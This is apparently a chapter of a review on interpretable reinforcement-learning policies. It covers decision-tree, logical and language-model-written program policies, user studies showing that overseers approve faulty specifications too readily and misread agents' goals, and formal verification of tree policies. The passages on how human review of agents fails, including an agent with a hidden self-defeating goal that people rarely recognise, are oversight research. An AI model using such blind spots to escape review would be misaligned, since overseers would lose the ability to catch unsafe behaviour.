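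A test can lack a clear meaning even when its inputs are accurately named. Kohler and colleagues let their trees test the difference between any two inputs. Some differences are easy to understand, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball. But their policy for Seaquest also subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. Another of their policies sets how much fertiliser to give a maize crop, and one of its tests subtracts the number of days since sowing from a measure of nitrogen. This policy exactly reproduces the actions of a human expert, who applied 27 units 39 days after sowing, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. A reader would struggle to recover this three-date schedule from the tests.

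### Choosing the vocabulary

A developer can generate many candidate features and use the fitting algorithm to select among them, instead of deciding in advance which ones a tree may use. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) did this for simulated cars that had to avoid one another at junctions. They defined eight operations, such as "find the next junction ahead", "find the next vehicle behind" and "subtract one speed from another". Combining up to six in a row gave 308 candidate features. They then used CART to fit a tree to 125,000 examples of the cars' actions, and pruned it.

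Every feature has an exact meaning in words, though some take effort to follow. For example, one possible combination is the difference between a car's speed and the speed of the next vehicle approaching the same junction on the other branch of the track.

Even the smallest trees evaluated predicted more than 90% of actions on average. With moderate pruning, their accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of that of trees given only the six features the target policy used. A tree with a plausible but wrong set of features did much worse. It received the distance, direction, speed and heading of nearby vehicles but no information about junctions, and it failed badly when it controlled the cars.

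However, the target policies were hand-written controllers, and Bewley and colleagues chose the operations so that the 308 features would include all six of the right ones. A trained network may rely on a quantity that no combination of the operations can express. The tree would then use the closest available feature instead, so its tests would be readable but wouldn't describe what the network relies on.

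In logical policies, experts supply predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as "a shark is close". A learning algorithm combines these into rules. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong. Rules from NUDGE, which learns logical policies, came second for interpretability, but its policy played worse than the top-rated one. A predicate can also hide details that matter to an overseer, who has to look up the definition to learn whether "close" means 10 pixels or 40.

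### Trees with memory

Some tasks require memory. Suppose a doctor treats every patient who has tested positive at any of the last three visits. Two patients who both test negative today may then need different treatment, and a tree that uses only today's result can't tell them apart.

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) presents trees designed for tasks like this. At each visit, the same tree receives the new observations and a history vector, a list of numbers carried over from the previous visit. Each leaf contains a probability for every action, the history vector for the next visit, and a prediction of the next observations. The training algorithm starts with a single test and splits a leaf only if this improves performance on held-out data.

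The tests are soft, like those of Silva and colleagues, and each uses a weighted sum of observations and history. At each visit the history is fixed, so its part of the sum only shifts the threshold. A reader can therefore read a tree that tests only medical observations, but the tree differs from visit to visit. Pace and colleagues also harden the tests for display, so the printed tree may not match the fitted one exactly.

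They fitted the trees to doctors' decisions instead of an agent's. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random case in which the doctor acted above one in which the doctor didn't, so guessing gets 0.5. In a simulation of the three-visit rule, the tree scored 0.99. When predicting which visits led to a brain scan for 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a tree without memory and 0.59 for a neural network with memory. History helped, but much of the doctors' behaviour remained unexplained.

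Five clinicians scored each model out of ten for how well they could understand it. The tree without memory got 9.3, POETREE 8.3 and the neural network 0.3. These scores don't show whether the clinicians could have used a tree to predict a decision.

The components of the history vector have no names, so an overseer can see that a patient's past has changed a threshold but not which past event changed it. This may be less of a problem if the tree passes on only the vector from the most probable leaf. The vector can then take no more values than the tree has leaves, and a reader could label each value by the visits that lead to it.

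### Trees as editable programs

A program can store its memory in named variables, do arithmetic and repeat a rule for every object of one type. Verma and colleagues introduced programmatic policies to reinforcement learning in 2018. The method trains a neural network, then uses it to guide a search through programs, often in a small purpose-built language (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, *Code to Control*, 2026). A small language makes the search easier but limits the policy to what the language can express.

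Kohler and colleagues distil networks into ordinary Python programs with a method called INTERPRETER. It works as follows:

1. Remove inputs that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. On Seaquest, this reduces the inputs from 172 to 54.
2. Add the difference between every pair of remaining inputs.
3. Fit trees to the network's actions with DAgger or VIPER's version of it, with a limit on the number of leaves, and keep the one with the highest return.
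4. Rewrite that tree as nested if-statements and merge redundant branches.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two. They also matched the networks on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but could not control Walker2d or Hopper. On the Atari games, trees without the differences from step 2 did not come close to the networks' performance, even with many nodes.

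Kohler and colleagues then edited the programs by hand. One of the Pong program's six conditions tested the opponent's height. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, which made no difference in the normal game and prevented a drop in score when the opponent stopped moving after each shot. Delfosse and colleagues had needed to train a new agent to fix the same fault.

Seaquest gives no points for collecting a diver, and the program did not bring divers to the surface. A new rule at the top of the program sends the submarine up when a certain diver coordinate is above zero. It raised the share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. The rule takes priority over all the others, including those that respond to sharks, so an engineer would also need to check how long the submarine survives. On Tennis, no single program matched the network. Two programs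 of 32 nodes, one for each side of the net, did better together than one program of 64 nodes.

These repairs were quick and needed no training. But in each case the editors already knew what was wrong, so the results are stronger evidence that people can fix a readable policy than that they can find its faults.

### Programs written by language models

Researchers have had language models write policies directly as programs. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) both use a language model in an evolutionary search for better programs. The finished program can run without the language model.

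Ahmed and colleagues gave a language model a list of game objects, the available actions and a record of play, but no description of how the game works. After each episode, the model revised its program. An early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's present height, often arrived late, and scored −8. The next version does this:

```
target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

paddle more than 4 pixels above target:  go down
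paddle more than 4 pixels below target:  go up
otherwise:                               stay
```

It scored 18. The opponent does not appear in the program, so an overseer can rule out the fault Delfosse and colleagues found, if the object list is accurate.

| Program | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, distilled by Kohler and colleagues | 19 lines | 15.5 points |
| Pong, written for Ahmed and colleagues | 19 lines, without comments | 18 points |
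| Flappy Bird, written for Ahmed and colleagues | About 60 lines, without comments | Survived all 20,000 steps |

The two Pong scores are not directly comparable, because the 18 comes from the program's best episode. But the programs are the same length, and the written one is much easier to understand because it computes one quantity that a person would recognise, where the ball is going. The distilled program has thresholds on rescaled coordinates, a test of the ball's horizontal position minus its vertical position, and actions named "left" and "right" that move the paddle down and up.

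The comments and variable names a language model writes also explain its code, and they can be wrong. In the Pong program, one comment describes looking about 10 steps ahead, but the code looks 5 ahead. Another describes holding the paddle at the centre, but the code leaves it where it is. In the Flappy Bird program, three tests of the bird's falling speed have no effect, because the program returns the same action whatever the result. A reader who skimmed it would think that speed mattered more than it does. An overseer therefore has to read the code itself, and reread it after each revision. Of 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best program already found in the same run.

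In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, read the simulator's source code before it wrote a policy. The finished programs received the same observations as trained networks. When the agent could test its programs in the simulator, they beat a standard network in 15 of 16 tasks. They did less well on walking robots when the agent had only recorded data.

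| Task | Program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 8 units against 9 | 85% of games won | 95% |
| StarCraft II, 8 mixed units against 9 | 100% of games won | 6% |
| Lunar lander, no wind | 290 | 228 |
| Two-legged walker | 296 | 209 |
| Walker2d, from mixed-quality records | 17 | 77 |

In the code for the second StarCraft task, one rule makes a ranged unit retreat when the nearest enemy melee unit is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the ranged unit attacked fewer than four steps ago. The code stores the time of the last attack in a variable called `last_shot`, so an overseer can read what this policy remembers, unlike the contents of POETREE's history vector.

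The same program also checks `size == 136`, so the retreat rule applies only when the unit's observation contains 136 numbers, as it does on this particular map. A reader could easily miss how narrow this makes the rule. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar dependence in four grid-world tasks. The programs succeeded every time with a 7 × 7 view, but in at most about 11% of episodes with a larger or smaller one. After the coding agent revised the programs once, without new test runs, success returned to nearly 100%.

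Programs can also contain assumptions taken from the simulator's source code. In a task with four rooms, the simulator always puts exactly one opening in each internal wall. A program written with access to the source code uses this fact to fill in walls it hasn't observed. It takes 28.4 moves on average, versus 34.4 for programs written without access. In a building where a wall had two doors, the program's map could be wrong. An overseer can find the assumption in the code, but would have to know the building to see that the assumption is false there.

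### Readable code with unreadable parts

*PolicyEvolve* claims that the rigour and "inherent interpretability of code ensure policy safety". Given the examples above, this claim is too strong even for short programs, and it does not hold at all when fitted numbers in the code determine the important decisions.

For HalfCheetah, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write 14 terms, such as forward speed, body angle and a regular rhythm. A search then fitted a weight for each pairing of a term with one of the robot's six motors, 84 weights in all. The robot travelled about 213 metres in 1,000 steps and earned a return of 3,959. Ahmed and colleagues found that its physical state mattered more than the rhythm. An overseer can read the terms, rule out any influence that isn't among them and see which have large weights, but nobody can predict from the 84 weights how the robot will react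 when it trips.

Zhang and colleagues' program for the same robot goes further. In a test with only 10,000 recorded steps, the coding agent chose kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts an action from the current state's similarity to recorded states. The code may be short, but its behaviour depends on many stored examples and their weights, which are no easier for a person to read than a network.

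Other designs combine readable rules with a neural network. Delfosse and colleagues cite BlendRL, which learns a mixture of a logical policy and a neural one because experts may not have named every concept a task needs. A reader of the logical rules then also has to know when the neural policy takes over. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code that decides where a humanoid robot should walk, when it should stop and where its hand should go, and a separate low-level controller carries out these commands. An overseer can read the plan for pressing a button and check its order and stopping conditions. The plan can still fail in ways that the code doesn't reveal. *HuGo* reports that reasonable-looking logic may fail when the controller follows a command inaccurately or the robot makes contact with an object.

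## Whether people can use trees to judge an agent

Even a small tree with well-named inputs is of little use if the overseer draws the wrong conclusions from it, and how often that happens depends on the task. An overseer can predict an agent's next action by following one path through the tree, but to decide whether the agent is safe, they must consider every situation it could get into and what its actions would lead to there. Researchers have tested people on both tasks, with very different results.

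### Predicting the next action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire with three policies for Cart-Pole: a hardened tree, a rule list and a neural network. A rule list is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action. The researchers reduced each of the network's weights to one of two values to make the arithmetic manageable. Participants worked out what each policy would do in five states. They finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The study's two hypotheses concerned ratings and completion times, so it is better evidence about effort than about accuracy.

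A larger study measured accuracy. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway, and then went through three stages:

1. Watch four eight-second clips of the car, choose its next actions from five options after each clip, and rate their own confidence.
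2. Make the same predictions again with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person got one of four formats: a tree, an ordinary written description, a simplified and indented description, or a program made of if-else statements.
3. Rate the explanation for usefulness, ease of use and trust.

In the second stage, people got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the ordinary text. Both effects are large for only four predictions, though they are estimates from a statistical model that also includes the participants' backgrounds, rather than raw differences between averages.

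Tambwekar and colleagues also computed a score that accounts for confidence. A correct answer adds 0.2 to 1 point, depending on how confident the person was, and a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it, so it can range from −8 to 8. Compared with the simplified text, the score was 2.5 points higher for trees and 1.4 points higher for programs.

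This is the best evidence that trees help people predict an agent's actions, but it comes from favourable conditions. The car's policy was a tree, so the explanation matched it exactly. With a surrogate tree, errors in the surrogate would add to the reader's own mistakes. The trees were also small, because the people who wrote them for an earlier part of the project were limited to a depth of four.

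Qian and colleagues ran a study with 50 participants on a tree distilled from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. In each of four trials, participants saw a game state and the tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study tested only one kind of model, so it can't show whether trees are easier to use than other kinds. The correct answers also came from the tree, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about what the network would do.

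The four published questions also don't match the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. The tree begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so nobody could trace a path through it from those values. Participants may have worked with a different version of the tree, but until this is clarified, we can learn little from the results about the tree in the paper.

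### Preference and felt understanding

In the highway study, participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, but they predicted the car's actions better with the tree. They found programs the hardest format to use, and one participant wrote that the program had made them "second guess" their first choice.

People with little computing experience got better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, and the advantage of trees and programs grew with experience. A tree that works well when an engineer tests it on colleagues may therefore serve a hospital manager less well than simplified text would.

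Half of the opening videos ended with the car reaching the finish line and half with a crash, but the same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the car finish had a more favourable attitude afterwards. This didn't noticeably change their predictions, but an overseer's general impression of an agent may likewise depend on which episode they happened to watch.

A feeling of understanding can be a poor guide to a tree's accuracy. Pace and colleagues gave five practising UK doctors a short presentation on several models of how doctors decide to order brain scans, without saying which model the team had developed. The doctors gave their highest mark to the tree without memory, although it was barely better than chance at separating the visits that led to a scan from those that didn't.

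Their comments were more informative than the marks. They said that a flow chart resembled how they work, ruling out diagnoses or treatments one after another. They also found the history vector hard to interpret.

### Judging whether a set of rules is safe

The most direct test of safety judgements used rules that describe an agent's permitted behaviour over time. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check such rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team must reach a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which don't move. Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and checks systems mathematically.

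The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. It can express, for example, that an agent must always keep away from a certain cell between steps 0 and 20, or must reach it at some point in that period. A set of such statements is called a specification. For each one, participants saw the starting layout and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
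- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because blue could satisfy it and still lose.

The third kind of specification is easy to miss. Suppose blue starts at home, and the specification requires blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the same 20 steps. Fetching the flag and carrying it back satisfies both requirements, but so does walking to the flag and staying there, because blue was already at home at step 0. The specification is therefore invalid, but anyone who first thinks of carrying the flag back is likely to approve it.

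Each participant judged 30 specifications, chosen at random from 60, and earned more money for more correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, and as decision trees with the statements as tests. The format had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the text, and they disagreed most about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. Since the text version contained no symbols, unfamiliar notation can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, but all of the specifications were short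 (17 to 49 symbols).

Participants tended to judge specifications valid, which Siu and colleagues call an affirmation bias. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose, and the second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it, although the question was about all possible plans.

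People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help a supervisor decide which of their judgements to recheck.

This test came late. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 that claimed people could understand such specifications, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

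### What an approval is worth

A bias towards approval makes an overseer's approval weak evidence of safety. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one policy in ten is unsafe, and that a reviewer approves 70% of the safe policies and 60% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 policies, the reviewer approves 630 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones. The share of unsafe policies among those approved is

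60 / (630 + 60) ≈ 8.7%

compared with 10% before the review. If three such reviewers judged independently and all approved, the share would still be about 6.5%. In practice it would probably be higher, because reviewers who all stop at the first successful plan will tend to miss the same faults.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under amendments agreed in 2026, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

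Knowing about a bias may not be enough to correct for it. Participants in the capture-the-flag study had practice questions with feedback and were paid for accuracy, but they still approved too often. To get better evidence, a provider could measure the bias by mixing policies with known faults into the ones that overseers review and recording how many of the faulty ones they approve.

### From specifications to tree policies

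A tree policy should be easier to judge than a specification in one respect. A specification may permit thousands of plans, all of which the reader has to consider, while a tree picks a single action in each state. If the agent always starts in the same place and its actions always have the same result, there is only one run to check, which a patient reader can follow to the end.

Some evidence suggests that people are better at checking single runs. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students and researchers who knew a similar logic decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often than those in the capture-the-flag study, but they had only two answers to choose from and all had relevant training. They too were right less often when the correct answer was "no".

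When the agent can start in many places, or its actions have uncertain results, the reader of a tree policy again has to think about every possible run. On the four-cell grid, the tree with the single leaf "down" fails from the left side, but a reader who imagines the agent starting at the top right sees it reach the goal and may be satisfied. Readers can try every starting point on a grid this small, but with thousands of states they have to choose which ones to try, and they may well choose those from which the agent succeeds.

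Tree policies are harder to interpret than specifications in another respect. A specification describes what happens over the whole game, such as whether blue reaches the flag. A tree contains only tests and actions, so readers have to work out the consequences step by step from their own knowledge of the environment. The trees that control agents are also often larger than these specifications.

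The two findings about format are compatible because the studies set different tasks. Tambwekar and colleagues asked for the next actions in a given situation, which people can read directly from a tree. Siu and colleagues asked whether anything could go wrong in a whole game, which people have to reason out themselves whatever the format. Some safety questions resemble the first task. For example, a person can confirm that an agent never attempts a forbidden action by checking every leaf, which is tedious in a large tree but requires no reasoning about the future. None of these experiments tested how reliably people do this.

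Siu and colleagues do not treat 45% as an estimate of how people would perform at work. Their participants were new to the task, did not know how often specifications were faulty, and lost only a small payment when they were wrong. Professional reviewers would have more practice and more at stake. They might also have seen many sound systems in a row, which could make them approve even more readily.

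The paper suggests three changes. Reviewers could choose the valid specification from several instead of accepting or rejecting one. They could also see example runs next to the rules. Their training could borrow from auditing and quality assurance, where people learn to look for ways rules can fail. All three changes would be easy to adapt to tree policies. For example, a developer could show reviewers two trees that differ in one branch and ask which is safer, or use a simulator to find the runs with the worst outcomes and show those first. Siu and colleagues did not test any of these ideas.

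### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

An overseer may also want to know an agent's aim. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned its reward by eating dots, one by eating energy pills and hunting ghosts, and one by staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so it learned to lose a life as quickly as possible. For each question, participants saw a game screen with an explanation of the agent's decision and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, none of which was a tree.

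| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

The third row matters most for trees, because a leaf provides the next action. People who knew the action did little better than chance at naming the goal, yet they rated their understanding almost as highly as they did with the video. Of the 48 answers they gave with the highest confidence, only 10 were right. A whole tree might be more informative, since its reader could compare the agent's actions across many situations. For example, a tree in which the agent moves towards ghosts that can kill it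 would look suspicious. But tracing one decision at a time probably won't reveal an agent's aim.

An overseer would most need to catch the fourth agent. Even with the video, people recognised it in only 45 answers out of 100. In 49 others, they thought it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. They did slightly better with the reward forecast, at 50.5%, because this was the only agent whose forecast rewards were negative. With the map, they most often thought it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that some participants, at least those who saw only the next action, preferred to believe that an agent wanted to survive or eat. If so, people may assume that an agent has a sensible goal, much as they assume that a set of rules is sound.

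The study has limitations. The survey took participants about 14 minutes and had no attention checks, and some participants found the explanations confusing. The agents also made moves that didn't suit their goals. But Towers and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that used different explanations and different questions about an agent's aims, and people also performed poorly and felt confident in those.

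### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

Developers usually want an explanation because something has gone wrong, so some researchers test whether people can use one to find a fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game screens on which the agent would have acted differently. So people can find faults with the right help, at least when the fault is a single missing input.

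Rachum and colleagues propose to go one step further and measure whether an explanation leads to a working repair. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, would work as follows:

1. The researchers put a known fault into an agent's training code or environment.
2. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs, receives the faulty agent, its source code and one explanation method.
3. The coding agent can use the method as often as it likes within a budget, run experiments, retrain the faulty agent and submit a repaired version.
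4. A separate program measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The repair score is

(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is an agent's performance, and the result is cut off at 0 and 1. If the healthy agent earns 100, the broken one 40 and the repaired one 85, the score is 0.75. The coding agent also attempts every repair without an explanation method. If it reaches 70 that way, for a score of 0.5, the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.25.

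One of the planned faults shows why this would be a demanding test for trees. An agent moves around a grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1, and the fault lowers its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth only 10 × 0.3², or 0.9, compared with 1 for the small one, so the agent goes to the small one. A tree distilled from this agent might clearly show it turning towards the nearest small treasure, but the tree would not contain the discount factor. Two other planned faults, one that limits the size of rewards during training and one that sets the large treasure's value too low, could produce a very similar tree. To repair the agent, the coding agent would have to work out which of the three faults was responsible.

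Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault by drawing attention to a real symptom unrelated to the cause. They also acknowledge that a language model reads explanations differently from a person. It can work through a tree with 1,000 leaves that no human reviewer would finish, so a good score from the model would not show that people can use the tree. They suggest comparing the coding agent's conclusions with those of about 12 experienced programmers.

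EvalXRL is still a design. The paper contains no scores and leaves the pilot run to a follow-up. The first results may not cover trees, because tree extraction is fifth on a list of seven candidate methods and Rachum and colleagues plan to begin with the first three or four.

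## Proving safety properties and explaining safety limits

People who check a set of rules for faults often stop after the first successful run. A computer can check the states they skip, and decision trees suit this kind of check. Each leaf of an axis-parallel tree covers a box of states, defined by lower and upper limits on some or all of the features, and the agent takes the same action everywhere in the box.

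Suppose a drone has this policy:

```
              altitude ≤ 50 ?
             /               \
           yes                no
            |                  |
      battery ≤ 20 ?         hover
       /         \
     yes          no
      |            |
     land        climb
```

An overseer wants to know whether the drone ever climbs with its battery at 10% or less. It never does, because only one leaf has the action "climb", and every state in its box has more than 20% battery. This single comparison proves the property for infinitely many states. The overseer then asks whether the drone always lands when its battery is at 10% or less. It does not, because the "hover" leaf has no limit on the battery, so its box includes an altitude of 60 metres with 5% battery. This counterexample shows the engineer which leaf to repair.

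For larger trees, engineers use a solver to search for a state that breaks the property. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. If it establishes that no such state exists, that proves the property.

### Checking trees and checking networks

Like both questions about the drone, robustness concerns the policy alone. A policy is robust if small errors in its inputs don't change the action. At 45 metres with 30% battery, the drone climbs. The nearest box with a different action begins just above 50 metres, so the drone still climbs if either reading is off by up to 5.

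Bastani and colleagues computed this margin for their 769-node Pong tree by measuring the distance to every leaf with a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. They then used the solver Reluplex to measure the same margin for a neural network, accepting a much coarser answer. Four states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and Reluplex had not finished the fifth after an hour.

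These times come from different software, so Kohler and colleagues doubt the comparison shows much about trees and networks in general. However, the gap also has a mathematical reason. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. For any one pattern of on and off units, the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to check. But 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a million billion. A solver can often rule out many patterns at once, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

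Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard several such questions are for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Here they are for an agent that either brakes or doesn't, depending on a set of sensors:

| Question | Tree | Single weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these sensor readings guarantee the action? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
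| How few readings have to flip to change the action? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Given some of the readings, in how many states does the agent brake? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is the smallest set of readings that guarantees the action? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no algorithm is that fast on every model unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

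The first question is a simple safety check, such as whether the agent brakes whenever sensor 3 detects an obstacle. To answer it with a tree, a program checks that every leaf compatible with that reading has the action "brake". To answer the third question, the program adds up the number of states covered by each "brake" leaf. With ten binary sensors, a leaf at depth three covers 2⁷, or 128, of the 1,024 states.

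The last row shows that trees aren't easy to check in every respect. Izza and colleagues' method removes redundant tests from the reason for a decision until no more can be removed, but finding the shortest possible reason is computationally hard even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues point out that their results describe the worst case and depend on the questions chosen. These results also concern one decision at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a whole model.

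Another limitation is that checking time depends on the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that computes the same function. An exact tree for the parity of twenty switches has more than a million leaves, while a network needs only a few dozen units. Checking a tree that large may be no faster than checking the network.

Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per task to check whether a network could output certain actions in a certain region of states. Consistent with the theory, proving that it couldn't took time that grew roughly exponentially with the network's size. They didn't measure proof times for trees.

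A tree can be small enough for a solver to verify but too large for a person to read. For example, Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for the running robot HalfCheetah into a tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree earned 96% of the network's return. In their paper on INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues criticise VIPER for producing trees with too many rules to be interpretable.

### Adding the environment

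The drone's tree can't show whether the drone will crash, because a crash also depends on wind, gravity and the motors. To prove a property of the policy acting in its environment, engineers need a world model, which describes how the state changes after each action.

A simple example is a heater with a single test. It heats if the temperature is at most 20 degrees and switches off otherwise. In the world model, heating raises the temperature by one degree per step, and switching off lowers it by one. The room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees and starts anywhere between 19 and 21.

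1. Cut the starting range at the tree's threshold. From 19 to 20 the heater heats, and from 20 to 21 it is off.
2. Apply the world model to each piece. The first moves to between 20 and 21, and the second to between 19 and 20.
3. Compare the result with the starting range. Both pieces are still between 19 and 21, so the next step can't lead anywhere new.

Two small calculations prove that the room stays within its limits for ever, from infinitely many starting temperatures.

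Bastani and colleagues used a similar argument for their simplified Pong, in which the opponent is a wall. The screen is 20 units high, and they assumed that the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so it can fall from the top and return within 40 steps. They used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for a starting state with the ball in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not return to that half within 40 steps. If there is none, the same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the player never loses.

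The Z3 solver found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, and adding a node to the tree removed it. Making the paddle one unit longer, without changing the tree, also worked. After each repair, another run of the solver proved that the player never loses. Each run took just under 5 seconds.

The proof for Cart-Pole was weaker. A tree with one test and two leaves scored a perfect 200 at keeping the pole up while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a simplified, linear version of the physics.

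### What happens after ten steps

Eight years later, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined much longer runs of Cart-Pole. Its verifier works like the heater calculation, but with boxes in four dimensions. It cuts the box of starting states along the boundaries of the leaves, moves each piece according to its leaf's action, and repeats. A moved piece is often slanted, so the verifier draws a new box around it, which may include states that the agent can't reach. Since the boxes cover every state the agent can reach, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but the extra states can cause a false "unsafe" verdict.

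König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, then selected three of each with nearly the maximum return. All six were provably safe for ten steps, in line with the earlier result. None was provably safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped at step 27. They also found actual episodes in which two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A developer who tested it on 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing a failure.

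Ranking the six Cart-Pole policies by return did not give the same order as ranking them by how long they were provably safe. Cart-Pole's reward depends entirely on staying within the safety limits, so return should be at least as good a guide to safety there as in other environments.

König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve the tree. They trace each unsafe box back through the steps that led to it, then start half of the new training episodes from the states they find. On Cart-Pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but lowered the average return from 496 to 423. Ordinary extra training, with the same checks, raised the number of provably safe steps to at least 85.2. No tree could be proved safe for 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory as the number of boxes grew.

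The method worked much better on Mountain Car, which has only two features. None of the original trees could get the car out of the valley within 200 steps from every start. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree proven to do this, compared with 46 of 60 for ordinary extra training. False alarms were rare, as 98.6% of the groups of starting states without a proof contained a real failure.

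### A proof about a surrogate

All of these proofs are about trees that control the agent. A proof about a surrogate tree does not cover the network. Bastani and colleagues found a fault in their Pong tree that the network did not have, but they add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to address this gap for teams of five drones that exchange messages while capturing targets on a grid. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 internal nodes and a fidelity of 97.9%. They then used PRISM, which computes the probability of events in a model, to check 18 properties. The computed chance of a collision was 0.3% per episode, below their limit of 1%.

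To carry this result over to the networks, they add the chance of a disagreement at each of 200 steps:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, and the other two safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. The chance of capturing every target differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees.

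The simulation is good evidence about the networks, but the trees don't strengthen it. PRISM's result isn't a strict proof about the trees either, because the model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one to reflect how mixed the records in a leaf were. It also estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 recorded runs.

A developer who needs a proof about a network has to verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes solvers that do this and return a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions. Larger networks take more computation to verify.

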